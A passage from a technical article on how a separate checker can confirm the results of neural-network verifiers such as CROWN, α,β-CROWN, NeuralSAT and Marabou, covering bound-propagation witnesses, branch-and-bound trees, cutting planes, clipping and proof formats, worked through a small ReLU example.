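In the target z1 - z2, z2 has a negative coefficient, so z1 gets its upper line and z2 its lower line, which gives z1 - z2 ≤ s1/2 + 1 - α·s2. With α = 0, the right-hand side is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The network reaches this maximum at (1, 1). With α = 1, the bound is 3, which is valid but looser. If a program used z2's upper line by mistake, the right-hand side would reduce to x2, and the program would wrongly report a maximum of 1.

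The coefficients in step 1 are the multipliers of a dual solution. In the pass for y they are 1 and 1, the same multipliers that the two slanted lines had before. When the pass uses a lower line with a coefficient of size |g_j|, it in effect gives the constraint z ≥ s a multiplier of α·|g_j| and the constraint z ≥ 0 a multiplier of (1 - α)·|g_j|. The terms cancel because the pass sets each coefficient to the value that cancels them.

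So the final function, x1 + 2, is not much use as a witness on its own. A checker could only confirm it by repeating the pass, which requires the lines.

To check a property that compares outputs, such as "y1 is at most y2", a checker should bound y1 - y2 in a single pass. If y1 = z1 and y2 = z1 - 1, the difference is always 1, but subtracting separate bounds on the two outputs gives an upper bound of 3. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, therefore append the property to the network as one more layer of weighted sums.

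The last step also depends on the shape of the input region. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a ball of radius ε around a point x0, where the worst case of g·x is g·x0 plus ε times a norm of g. If the ball is Euclidean, that norm is a square root, which is usually irrational. A witness can replace it with a slightly larger rational number r, and the checker confirms that r is non-negative and that r² is at least the sum of the squared coefficients of g.

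Networks with skip connections, where a layer's output feeds several later layers, need extra care. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) generalises the pass to such networks. Its algorithm adds up the coefficients from every path into a neuron before choosing the neuron's line. Suppose the target is 2·z1 - z1, with the two terms arriving by different paths. Added up, they give a coefficient of 1 and a bound of 2. Treated separately with α = 0, they give 2·(s1/2 + 1), which can be as large as 4. That bound is still valid, but a program that lost one of the paths or counted a constant twice could produce a false one.

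### Checking a neuron's lines without division

Step 2 is ordinary arithmetic, so in exact arithmetic the pass can go wrong only if a line is invalid. An upper line a·s + b is valid on [l, u] exactly when it lies on or above the ReLU at both endpoints:

- a·l + b ≥ max(0, l)
- a·u + b ≥ max(0, u)

The conditions are necessary because l and u belong to the interval. They are sufficient because the ReLU is convex, so between l and u it is on or below the segment joining its endpoint values, and that segment is on or below the line.

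The lower line is α·s for some α in [0, 1]. It never exceeds max(0, s), because α·s ≤ s when s ≥ 0 and α·s ≤ 0 when s < 0. This holds for every s, so the lower line is valid whatever l and u are.

The same test covers stable neurons. The upper line for an always-on neuron is z ≤ s (a = 1, b = 0), which passes exactly when l ≥ 0. The upper line for an always-off neuron is z ≤ 0, which passes exactly when u ≤ 0.

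The slope of the usual upper line, u/(u - l), often has to be rounded, which is acceptable if the intercept is large enough to make up for the error. With l = -2 and u = 1, the line is z ≤ s/3 + 2/3. Suppose the verifier rounds this to 0.333·s + 0.666. At s = 1 the rounded line gives 0.999, which is less than 1, so the checker rejects it. With an intercept of 0.667, the line gives 0.001 at s = -2 and 1 at s = 1, so it passes.

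The checker can compute the intercept itself. For a given slope a, the smallest valid b is the larger of max(0, l) - a·l and max(0, u) - a·u, which takes two multiplications and no division. A slope that is off by δ then raises the line by at most |δ|·(u - l) anywhere on the interval. In the example, the slope is off by about 0.00033 and the interval has length 3, which gives the 0.001 above. Even a very inaccurate slope produces a valid line. With a = 0, the line is z ≤ u, which is the interval bound.

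This also means that the witness doesn't have to include upper slopes. The checker can divide u by u - l in ordinary floating point, ignore the rounding, and then set the intercept exactly. (Zhang and colleagues write their lines as α·(s + β) and warn of numerical trouble when α is close to zero. A witness that stores intercepts directly avoids this.)

The choice of α affects how large an input change the verifier can certify. Zhang and colleagues choose it adaptively, setting it to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On the larger ReLU image classifiers in their main comparison, the adaptive rule certified input changes 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did.

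### What a false limit does

The endpoint test shows that a line is valid on [l, u]. It doesn't show that the pre-activation stays in [l, u].

Suppose a witness for the running example gives -2 as the lower limit on s1 and s2, which is correct, and 0.5 as the upper limit, which is false because both can reach 2. The line through (-2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is z ≤ 0.2·s + 0.4, and it passes the endpoint test on [-2, 0.5]. The backward pass then gives

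y ≤ 0.2·(s1 + s2) + 0.8 = 0.4·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 1.2.

Every step after the false limit is correct, yet y equals 2 at (1, 0). At that input, s1 is 1 and the neuron outputs 1, but the line limits z1 to at most 0.6. A checker that accepted these limits would also accept "y is at most 1.5", which is false at (1, 0).

A witness with a false upper limit can arise without an attacker, either from a rounding error like the one in 16,777,216 + 1 or from a bug that reuses limits from a different input region.

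False limits on a neuron are harmless if no pass uses that neuron's upper line. In the bound on z1 - z2, the coefficient on z2 was negative, so the pass used only z2's lower line, which is valid for every value of s2. The bound of 2 would still be true if the witness gave false limits for s2.

### The induction over layers

To rule out false limits, the checker must confirm each limit it relies on. It can do this with a backward pass, which can bound a hidden neuron's pre-activation just as it bounds the output. For the false witness above, the pass for s1 ends immediately because s1 = x1 + x2 is already a function of the inputs. The pass gives a limit of 2, which is larger than 0.5, so the checker rejects the witness.

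For neurons further in, the pass for one limit relies on other limits, so it is worth stating exactly why this is not circular. Suppose that for every hidden neuron the checker has confirmed l ≤ s ≤ u by a calculation that uses only

- the input region and the network's weights,
- lower lines with α between 0 and 1 for neurons in earlier layers, and
- upper lines for neurons in earlier layers, each of which passes the endpoint test on that neuron's own limits.

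Then l ≤ s ≤ u is true for every hidden neuron and every input in the region.

The proof is by induction on the layers. In the first layer, s is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the calculation uses no lines and the limits hold. If the limits hold in every layer before layer k, then at any input in the region, the pre-activation of every earlier neuron lies within its limits, so every line the calculation used holds there. Replacing terms by true inequalities gives a true inequality, so the confirmed limits for layer k hold at every input in the region. The same argument covers the target, which comes after the last hidden layer.

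In a network with skip connections, "earlier layers" means the neurons that feed into a given neuron, directly or indirectly. The argument holds as long as no neuron feeds into itself.

In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues already compute limits in this order, applying their bound repeatedly from the first layer to the last to get l and u for each neuron. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes this computation as a recursion that calls the backward pass on each neuron whose limits it needs and ends at the inputs, whose limits are known.

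This dependence is easy to overlook in the published algorithms. Xu and colleagues prove that their backward pass is sound if each operation's replacement rule is valid. Their pseudocode does not mention the intermediate bounds, and a footnote explains that some rules also need them. Someone who wrote a checker from the pseudocode alone could easily accept these bounds without checking them.

### Four ways to justify the limits

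The running example has only one hidden layer, where intervals already give exact limits. Adding a second layer with one neuron, t = y - 2.5 and w = ReLU(t), makes the options differ. Since y never exceeds 2, t never exceeds -0.5 and w is always 0.

The cheapest option is for the checker to compute every limit by interval bound propagation, with no witness at all. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the rule for a weighted sum: the upper limit uses the upper limits of terms with positive weights and the lower limits of terms with negative weights. In the example, y lies in [0, 4], so t lies in [-2.5, 1.5]. The upper line for w is then

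w ≤ 0.375·t + 0.9375 = 0.375·y,

and a backward pass from there gives w ≤ 0.375·(x1 + 2) ≤ 1.125.

Alternatively, t's upper limit can have its own linear witness. The backward pass for t gives t ≤ x1 + 2 - 2.5 = x1 - 0.5 ≤ 0.5. The upper line for w becomes w ≤ (t + 2.5)/6 = y/6, which gives the bound w ≤ 0.5.

| Source of t's upper limit | Limit on t | Bound on w |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, with no backward pass for w either | 1.5 | 1.5 |
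| Intervals, then a backward pass for w | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| A backward pass for t, then one for w | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True maximum | -0.5 | 0 |

So the property "w is at most 1" can be proved only with a witness for t. Neither option shows that t is always negative, which would require a case split.

Intervals get looser with every layer, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* notes that they often become vacuous on deep networks. Xu and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. They took a Transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, trained it normally, and asked for how many test sentences they could prove the right answer when an attacker may replace one word with a synonym. Intervals alone proved it for 0.6% of sentences. Carrying linear functions of the input forward through the network, a cheaper relative of the backward pass, proved it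 for 60.6%, and using the limits from that method in a final backward pass gave 65.0%. The gap nearly disappeared when they trained Transformers with the verification method as part of the objective: 76.6% with intervals and 77.4% with intervals followed by a backward pass. (On a normally trained LSTM, an older kind of language network, no method proved more than 0.6%.)

A checker that recomputes only interval bounds may be good enough for networks trained to be verified that way, but for most other networks it will probably reject true properties that the verifier proved with tighter bounds.

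The opposite extreme is to give every neuron its own linear witness. Intervals can sometimes give tighter limits than this, although the α,β-CROWN tutorial calls it the simplest and tightest source of limits. In the running example, u equals |l|, so Zhang and colleagues' rule sets α to 1. This gives the earlier lower bound of -2 on y, while intervals give 0. A checker can compute both and keep the better one for each limit, because intervals take very little extra computation.

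Xu and colleagues also warn that running a backward pass for every neuron can take a lot of computation, but verifiers can skip some of it. A neuron that is always off needs only a proof that its upper limit is at most 0, and one that is always on needs only a proof that its lower limit is at least 0. The lines are then z = 0 and z = s, respectively, whatever the other limit is, so for each such neuron the witness needs one pass instead of two and doesn't have to store a number.

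If the new neuron is instead t = y - 3.5, interval arithmetic gives t in [-3.5, 0.5], so the neuron looks unstable and the bound on w is 0.375. A backward pass gives t ≤ -0.5, so w is exactly 0. Because this bound is 0.5 below zero, the pass can use crude slopes and still prove that t is negative.

LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, exploits this. It runs intervals first, then backward passes only for neurons that intervals leave unstable. They justify the shortcut by saying that interval limits on stable neurons are already as tight as CROWN's, but this is not always true. For the neuron y + 1, intervals give an upper limit of 5 and a backward pass gives 4. The shortcut still loses nothing, because y + 1 is always on and its line is z = s with either limit. The slides for *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describe a similar hybrid, GPUPoly, which is as precise as DeepPoly and much faster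 on most networks. The exception they name is a type of network trained to resist attacks.

The remaining option is to include witnesses only where they affect the result. Luna has a mode like this, CROWN-IBP, which takes every hidden limit from intervals and runs one backward pass at the end. It takes less computation but gives looser bounds. A verifier that exports witnesses could be more selective, since it has access to the property and the margin by which it holds. After a successful run, it could replace a neuron's witness with intervals, test whether the property can still be proved, and keep the replacement if so. Witnesses for neurons that only ever have negative coefficients can be replaced immediately. For the others, a rough guide is the neuron's coefficient in the final pass times the height of its upper line at s = 0. For w in the example, that height is 0.9375 with interval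 limits and about 0.42 with the linear witness, so t's witness is worth keeping.

### How large the witness gets

The size depends mostly on how many passes share a slope. A network like those in ACAS Xu has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and in the worst case all 300 neurons are unstable. Each neuron in layer k needs a lower and an upper bound, and computing each bound takes one pass through the 50·(k - 1) earlier neurons. If every pass has its own slopes, layer k needs up to 5,000·(k - 1) values of α, which comes to 75,000 over six layers. The final pass for the property adds at most 300 more.

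| Slopes in the witness | Values of α, at most | Bound on w in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final pass only, with intervals for all limits | 300 | 1.125 |
| One per neuron, shared by all passes | 300 | 0.5 |
| One per neuron for each starting layer and direction | 1,800 | 0.5 |
| One per neuron for each pass | 75,300 | 0.5 |

With plain CROWN, the checker could apply Zhang and colleagues' rule for α itself, so the witness would contain no slopes. The checker would then repeat the verifier's calculation in safer arithmetic, and the only question would be how much computation that takes. Sharing slopes is less attractive for verifiers that optimise them, because the best slope differs from target to target. Luna stores its slopes by the layer where the pass starts and keeps separate sets for lower and upper bounds. LeCates and Wu report that using one set for both often gives looser bounds.

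For wider networks, separate slopes for every pass soon become impractical. Six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons would need up to 31 million values, about 126 megabytes at 32 bits each, compared with 6,144 values if all passes share them. If interval bounds show that 90% of the neurons are stable, the verifier needs passes for only a tenth as many neurons, and each pass needs a tenth as many slopes, so the 75,000 values for ACAS Xu shrink to about 750.

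Another format, based on the forward method that Xu and colleagues describe, stores two linear functions of the input for each neuron. The checker can confirm each function from those of the previous layer, without going back to the input each time. For the ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, this takes 12 numbers per neuron, or 3,600 in total. For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, it takes 6,146 numbers per neuron, so the format suits only networks with few inputs.

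A witness may also list the intermediate bounds, two numbers per neuron. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this, and its checker repeats each step and compares the result with the supplied bounds. All the passes can run in parallel, since each reads the earlier bounds it needs from the witness. The induction still applies as long as every pass succeeds. However, a small rounding error can make a bound fail. If rounding led the verifier to report t ≤ 0.4999999, the checker would compute 0.5 and reject the witness. The verifier should therefore widen its intermediate bounds slightly before exporting them, and recompute its final bound from the widened ones.

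If the witness contains only slopes, the checker computes and uses its own intermediate bounds. The witness then has no bounds that could be false or narrowly fail a check, but the checker has to finish each layer before starting the next.

A checker that compares bounds should test whether its own bound is at least as tight as the supplied one, not whether the two are equal, because two implementations of the same method can differ by far more than rounding error. LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, on the same ACAS Xu instances with the same learning rate and number of optimisation steps. The average width of the output bounds was 867 with Luna and 883 with auto_LiRPA.

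Luna keeps the tightest limit that any optimisation step has found for a neuron, so the slopes from the last step may not reproduce it. An exporter therefore has to save each limit with the slopes used to prove it, including the upper ones. Those slopes still prove the limit if earlier limits have since become tighter. The smallest valid intercept for slope a is the largest value of max(0, s) - a·s on [l, u], which cannot grow when the interval shrinks, so the same slopes give the same bound or a better one. This would no longer be guaranteed if the checker recomputed the upper slopes from the tighter limits.

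### Smooth activations

The backward pass is the same for tanh, sigmoid and other smooth activations, but the endpoint test fails because it relies on convexity. Tanh is convex only for negative s. For positive s it is concave, so its graph lies above the line segment between two of its points. On [0, 2], for example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0.964) meets tanh at both endpoints, but at s = 1 the line is at 0.482 and tanh is at 0.762.

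For an interval that contains 0, Zhang and colleagues take as upper line the one that passes through the left endpoint and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0, which they find by binary search. The checker doesn't need to repeat the search if the witness includes d. It can confirm an upper line a·s + b on [l, u] in two steps:

- At s = l, the line is at or above tanh(l).
- At s = 0 and at s = u, the line is at or above the tangent to tanh at d.

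To the right of 0 the curve is concave, so it lies at or below this tangent and hence at or below the line. To the left of 0 the curve is convex, and the line is at or above it at both l and 0, so the line is also at or above it everywhere between them. The argument for lower lines is symmetric. An inaccurate d only makes the test harder to pass.

Exact fractions are no longer enough, because tanh(l) is irrational for every non-zero fraction l. The checker needs reliable upper and lower limits on such values, and the code that computes them joins the trusted computing base. Every further operation would also need its own test in the checker and a proof that the test is right, including the multiplication, division and trigonometric functions that α,β-CROWN already handles.

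## Exporting an α,β-CROWN branch-and-bound run

A single backward pass on the running example gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, handles such properties by splitting the problem into cases and running a backward pass in each one. Its name refers to the slopes α of the lower lines and the multipliers β on the conditions that define a case. A checker that has α, β and the tree of cases can repeat the final calculations without repeating the search.

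According to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to optimise α for the output bound and the intermediate bounds together. It adds cutting planes, and on smaller networks it can also give the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, as a mixed-integer program. A GPU can process tens of thousands of cases at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

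Many proofs apparently don't need a branch-and-bound tree. SuperSimple runs only CROWN and then CROWN with optimised slopes, yet in the regular track it got more than a quarter as many credited "holds" answers as α,β-CROWN.

### What β does

Consider the function 2·x1 + x2 on the input square. Its maximum is 3, at (1, 1). Now suppose the verifier has split on the first neuron and is working on the case s1 ≤ 0. The point (1, 1) doesn't belong to this case, but a bound computed over the whole square ignores that. The verifier can use the condition by subtracting a multiple of it. For any β ≥ 0,

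2·x1 + x2 ≤ 2·x1 + x2 - β·s1 = (2 - β)·x1 + (1 - β)·x2.

The inequality holds because s1 ≤ 0 makes -β·s1 non-negative. With β = 1, the right-hand side is x1, which is at most 1. The function equals 1 at (1, -1), so this bound is the exact maximum for the case.

The verifier doesn't have to find the best β, because any nonnegative β gives a valid bound. With β = 0.9 the bound is 1.2, and with β = 0 it is 3 again. A negative β can give a false bound. With β = -1, the same formula would give an upper bound of 0 on -x1 - x2 in this case, although -x1 - x2 equals 2 at (-1, -1).

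In the backward pass, β changes one step. Let g be the coefficient of a split neuron's output when the pass reaches it.

- If the case has the neuron on (s ≥ 0), the pass replaces z by s and adds β·s, so the coefficient on s becomes g + β.
- If the case has the neuron off (s ≤ 0), the pass replaces z by 0 and subtracts β·s, so the coefficient on s becomes -β.

β is therefore the dual multiplier on the split condition in the relaxed linear program. As in plain CROWN, each slope α divides a multiplier between the constraints z ≥ s and z ≥ 0. This also works in reverse. If a linear-programming solver returns multipliers p and q for these two constraints, then α = p/(p + q). So when the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the linear program. (α,β-CROWN can do better than that optimum, since it also optimises the intermediate bounds.)

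A verifier that uses a linear-programming solver could export its dual solution in this form. The backward pass would compute the other multipliers from the network's weights, so there would be no residual to repair.

In exact arithmetic, any α in [0, 1] and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the checker only has to confirm that the values are in range and evaluate the pass again. Gradient ascent rarely reaches the exact optimum, but this only makes the bound looser.

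### Three leaves for the running example

To prove that y is at most 2.5, the verifier can first split on s1 and then, in the case s1 ≥ 0, on s2. This gives a tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Neuron outputs | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| s1 ≤ 0 | z1 = 0, z2 ≤ s2/2 + 1 | (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0 | z1 = s1, z2 = s2 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≤ 0 | z1 = s1, z2 = 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 |

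Every input belongs to at least one leaf, so y ≤ 2 on the whole square. This bound equals the true maximum. All the β are 0 in this example.

The second split is necessary. When s1 ≥ 0 and s2 is still undecided, the pass gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3, which is no better than the bound at the root. A positive β doesn't help, because the worst point, (1, 1), satisfies s1 ≥ 0.

The same tree also gives an intermediate bound that a single pass couldn't. For the second-layer neuron t = y - 2.5, each leaf proves t ≤ -0.5, so the neuron's output w is always 0.

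### What the checker tests

The checker must first confirm that the leaves cover the region. If the witness stores a tree, each inner node records the neuron being split, and the checker only needs to verify that the node has branches for both s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0. The overlap at s = 0 is harmless. Without the leaf where s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0, the witness would prove nothing about the point (1, 0), where y reaches its maximum.

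α,β-CROWN can also split the input box instead of a neuron. The two halves must then share exactly the same dividing value. If each half stored its own rounded limits, there could be a thin gap between them that no leaf covers.

The property may also need several proofs. A ten-class classifier is wrong if any of the nine incorrect classes scores highest, so the witness needs either nine trees or one tree whose leaves each prove nine bounds.

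Next, the checker recomputes each leaf's bound from its α and β and ignores the value the verifier computed. Because the verifier closed the leaf in floating point, the exact bound may fall just short of what the property requires. An exporter can look for such leaves before writing the file, and optimise their α and β further or split them again.

The checker also needs valid intermediate bounds in every leaf. Bounds that hold on the whole input region also hold in each leaf, because a leaf contains only some of the region's inputs. The witness can therefore include a proof of one set of bounds at the root and reuse those bounds in every leaf, changing only the ones on split neurons. In the first leaf, for example, the upper bound on s1 drops from 2 to 0.

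The verifier may also tighten other bounds at a node. The backward pass that proves such a bound uses β on the split conditions between the root and that node, so the bound is valid only at that node and its descendants. A checker that reused the first leaf's upper bound of 0 on s1 in the third leaf would wrongly conclude that y ≤ 0 there, since y is 2 at (1, 1).

Some cases contain no inputs at all. Suppose the verifier also splits on t and reaches the case where s1, s2 and t are all at least 0. In this case t = 2·x1 - 2.5, which is at most -0.5, so no input satisfies all three conditions. With a multiplier β on t ≥ 0, the pass gives

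y ≤ 2·x1 + β·(2·x1 - 2.5) ≤ 2 - 0.5·β,

which can be as low as the verifier likes. The bound is still correct, because there is no input for which it could fail. The checker can treat this leaf like any other, and β does the work of a Farkas vector (Marabou's proof trees store one at each leaf).

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxation without removing any real counterexample. It gets a non-negative multiplier in the pass, just like a split condition.

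In the running example, a cut makes splitting unnecessary. The cut uses the mixed-integer encoding, where δ is 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. With limits of -2 and 2, each neuron satisfies z ≤ 2·δ and z ≤ s + 2·(1 - δ). Suppose some input has y above 2.5.

1. Adding the second inequality for both neurons gives y ≤ 2·x1 + 4 - 2·(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 6 - 2·(δ1 + δ2).
2. Since y is above 2.5, δ1 + δ2 is below 1.75.
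3. δ1 and δ2 are whole numbers, so δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. This is the cut.
4. Adding the first inequality for both neurons gives y ≤ 2·(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption.

To confirm this, a checker only has to add up inequalities and round down once, but it needs the derivation. If it accepted cuts without one, a witness could include the cut z1 + z2 ≤ 1.5 with a multiplier of 1 and so "prove" the false property that y is at most 1.5.

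A mixed-integer solver normally returns only the final inequality for each cut, not its derivation. An exporter can then use a solver that logs derivations, prove each cut with a separate small branch-and-bound tree, or drop the cuts and split further.

Cuts from the verifier's own search are easier to export. BICCOS, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN, infers cuts from cases that the verifier has already closed. In the tree above, the leaf s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0 proves y ≤ 2, so no counterexample to "y is at most 2.5" has both neurons on. This gives the same cut, δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1, with the closed leaf as its proof. The checker has to process the leaf first and make sure that the leaf's bound doesn't depend on the cut, since otherwise the argument would be circular.

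When α,β-CROWN leaves a whole problem to Gurobi, there may be no tree to export. The exporter would need Gurobi's branches and a proof for each, or α,β-CROWN would have to prove the property again by its usual method.

### Clipping

A newer technique causes a similar difficulty. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues base *Clip-and-Verify* on the observation that each backward pass produces a linear function of the input, which verifiers usually discard if it doesn't close the case. α,β-CROWN added their method for the 2025 contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

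In the running example, the pass at the root gives y ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample to "y is at most 2.5" must therefore have x1 above 0.5, and the verifier can shrink the input box to x1 in [0.5, 1]. On the smaller box, s1 and s2 lie in [-0.5, 2], so each slanted line becomes z ≤ 0.8·s + 0.4. A second pass then gives

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

so no counterexample exists, and the verifier never had to split.

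Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their other method, complete clipping, tightens the bound on a chosen neuron and uses the same device as β. To find a lower bound on a·x + c for inputs that satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0, it uses

a·x + c ≥ (a + β·g)·x + c + β·h for any β ≥ 0,

and takes the smallest value of the right-hand side over the box. The verifier searches for the best β, which Zhou and colleagues report is about 880 times faster than solving the corresponding linear program with Gurobi. A checker would only need to evaluate the formula once with the stored β.

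The constraints g·x + h ≤ 0 come from the property, as in the example, or from a split, and they also need proofs. If the split neuron is beyond the first layer, its condition isn't linear in the inputs, so the verifier uses a linear bound on the neuron instead. The witness must include the slopes used to derive that bound.

The order of the steps also matters. The limit s1 ≥ -0.5 in the example is false on the original square, where s1 can be -2. It holds only for possible counterexamples, and only because of the first pass. A checker built on the induction over layers would reject this limit unless the witness also recorded the clip and the checker verified the clip before using the new limits. The second pass proves y ≤ 2.4 only where x1 is at least 0.5, so the two passes together prove only y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square.

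An exporter could avoid these complications by switching clipping off, but the tree might then become much larger. Zhou and colleagues report that clipping cut the number of cases by up to 96% on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, so a run without it could need 25 times as many cases.

### What a complete export would contain

| Data | What the checker tests |
|---|---|
| The split at each inner node | Both cases are present |
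| α for each neuron whose lower line a pass uses | 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 |
| β for each condition between the root and the leaf | β ≥ 0 |
| Intermediate bounds, for the root or for a single node | A backward pass proves each one, using only conditions that hold at that node |
| Each cut and its multiplier | The derivation is correct and the multiplier is non-negative |
| Each clip, in order | Its constraint has a proof from earlier steps, and any multiplier is non-negative |

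The exporter has to save α and β when the verifier closes a leaf, before the GPU reuses the memory. It can discard the slopes from subproblems that the verifier later split, unless a cut, a clip or a tightened bound depends on them.

α,β-CROWN doesn't appear to export this data today. In the tutorial's opening examples, its programming interface returns bounds, a status ("verified", "falsified" or "unknown") or, for a minimisation problem, the lowest cost found and the inputs that give it. The developers' description for the 2026 competition mentions no proof file, and neither does the description of NeuralSAT, which came fourth. In TorchLean, George and colleagues mention branch-and-bound trees as a possible addition to their witnesses (they also use the letter β, but for whether a neuron is on or off).

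### The NeuralSAT group's proof format

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, from the group behind NeuralSAT, define a simpler export format called APTP (activation pattern tree proof) in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. They modified α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou to produce it. An APTP file lists the leaves of the tree, each as a set of conditions such as "neuron 4 is below 0" or "neuron 2 is at least 0". It contains no α, β or intermediate bounds, and the weights stay in the network file.

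APTPchecker first tests that the leaves form a proper binary tree. For each leaf, it then builds a mixed-integer program from the network, the negated property and the leaf's conditions, and uses Gurobi to check whether the program has a solution. If Gurobi finds no solution for any leaf, the checker accepts the proof.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of code, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have about 20,000 each. But those 800 lines don't include Gurobi. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* assumes Gurobi is correct and suggests that users could run several solvers to guard against errors. The paper also uses CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program, to test a simplified checker of about 100 lines with a stand-in for Gurobi's answers. CrossHair confirmed the required conditions on 58 paths before it ran out of time.

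This design makes the export easy, but it leaves a large floating-point program in the trusted computing base. On one problem in Hoen and Gleixner's experiments with SCIP, a single wrongly closed leaf produced a false "infeasible", and a wrong answer from Gurobi would have the same effect here. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT also use Gurobi for some problems, so the same bug could affect both the verifier and the checker.

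Gurobi can also go beyond the verifier's argument by splitting on neurons that a leaf leaves undecided. A tree with only a root is a valid APTP proof, and APTPchecker will accept it if Gurobi can solve the whole problem. Acceptance is therefore evidence for the verifier's answer, but little evidence that its bounds were right.

The group tested the checker on 400 true properties of 16 ReLU networks, with between 64 and 3,920 neurons, and gave each problem 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together. They left out ACAS Xu, where verifiers split the input instead of the neurons, and residual networks, which the checker doesn't support yet. The results were as follows:

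| Tools | Fully connected networks (of 200) | Convolutional networks (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 |

This comparison includes each verifier's running time, so it isn't a fair test of the checkers alone. To test them separately, Duong and colleagues extracted APTP proofs from 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with APTPchecker.

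APTPchecker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs from each of four configurations, two of α,β-CROWN and two of NeuralSAT. Two optimisations together raised the number of solved problems by 46%. One tries to show that a neuron is always on or always off, so that Gurobi doesn't have to consider both cases, and it raised the number by 36% alone. The other checks a leaf's parent after the leaf passes, and skips the leaf's sibling if the parent passes too. It raised the number by only 5% alone.

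The shape of the proofs depended on the verifier:

| Best configuration | Leaves per proof, mean / median | Undecided neurons per leaf problem, mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 / 36 | 601 / 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 / 180 | 414 / 179 |

For these networks, the size of the missing slopes is probably not the main obstacle to a full export. As a rough estimate from these figures, a tree with 230 leaves and 414 undecided neurons in each would need about 95,000 values of α for the final passes, or less than 400 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The intermediate bounds would need their own slopes, but the leaves could share the bounds proved at the root.

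### How little a witness may need

A witness can be much simpler than the run that produced it. In a worked example, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, apply NeuralSAT to a network with two hidden neurons:

- inputs x1 in [-1, 1] and x2 in [-2, 2]
- z3 = ReLU(s3), where s3 = -0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1
- z4 = ReLU(s4), where s4 = x1 + x2 - 1
- output x5 = -z3 + z4 - 1, with the property that x5 is at most 0

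NeuralSAT needs four iterations. It first computes x5 ≤ 1, which isn't enough. It then tries the case where the second neuron is off, proves x5 ≤ -1 there, and records that any counterexample must have this neuron on. From that it deduces that s3 is at least 0.5, so the first neuron is on too. Finally, a linear-programming solver finds that the remaining constraints contradict each other.

A witness in terms of α needs only two leaves, each with one slope. When the second neuron is off, α = 0 gives x5 ≤ -1. When it is on, α = 1 gives x5 ≤ -s3 + s4 - 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 - 3 ≤ -0.5. The checker doesn't need the recorded clause, the deduction about s3 or the solver's answer.

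The property also has a witness without a split. The limits on s4 are -4 and 2, so its slanted line is z4 ≤ (s4 + 4)/3. With α = 2/3 for the first neuron, the x2 terms cancel and the pass gives x5 ≤ (2/3)·(x1 - 1) ≤ 0. But this proof has no margin. Any other slope gives a bound above 0, and no binary floating-point number equals 2/3, so an exporter would have to recover the exact fraction. The two-leaf tree proves the property with a margin of 0.5, using slopes that every floating-point format can store exactly.

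## Marabou's proof trees

Marabou is an older verifier that combines a linear-programming solver with case splits. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) changed it to record the reasons for each step of its search. They knew of no other verifier at the time that could support a "holds" answer with a proof. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes proof production as an optional module of the released tool. The witness is a tree of on/off cases, with a vector of multipliers at each leaf and some extra proved limits at the nodes.

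### A sum that cannot reach zero

Marabou searches for a counterexample, which it describes by equations A·V = 0, limits l ≤ V ≤ u and the ReLU constraints. V lists the inputs, pre-activations and neuron outputs, and for each ReLU an extra variable a = z - s, which is never negative. A constant becomes a variable whose lower and upper limits are equal. With this encoding, a case split only changes limits. The "on" case sets s ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the "off" case sets s ≤ 0 and z ≤ 0. (The 2022 version added the equation z = s instead.)

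In the running example, a counterexample to "y is at most 2.5" must satisfy these equations:

- x1 + x2 - s1 = 0
- x1 - x2 - s2 = 0
- z1 + z2 - y = 0
- z1 - s1 - a1 = 0
- z2 - s2 - a2 = 0

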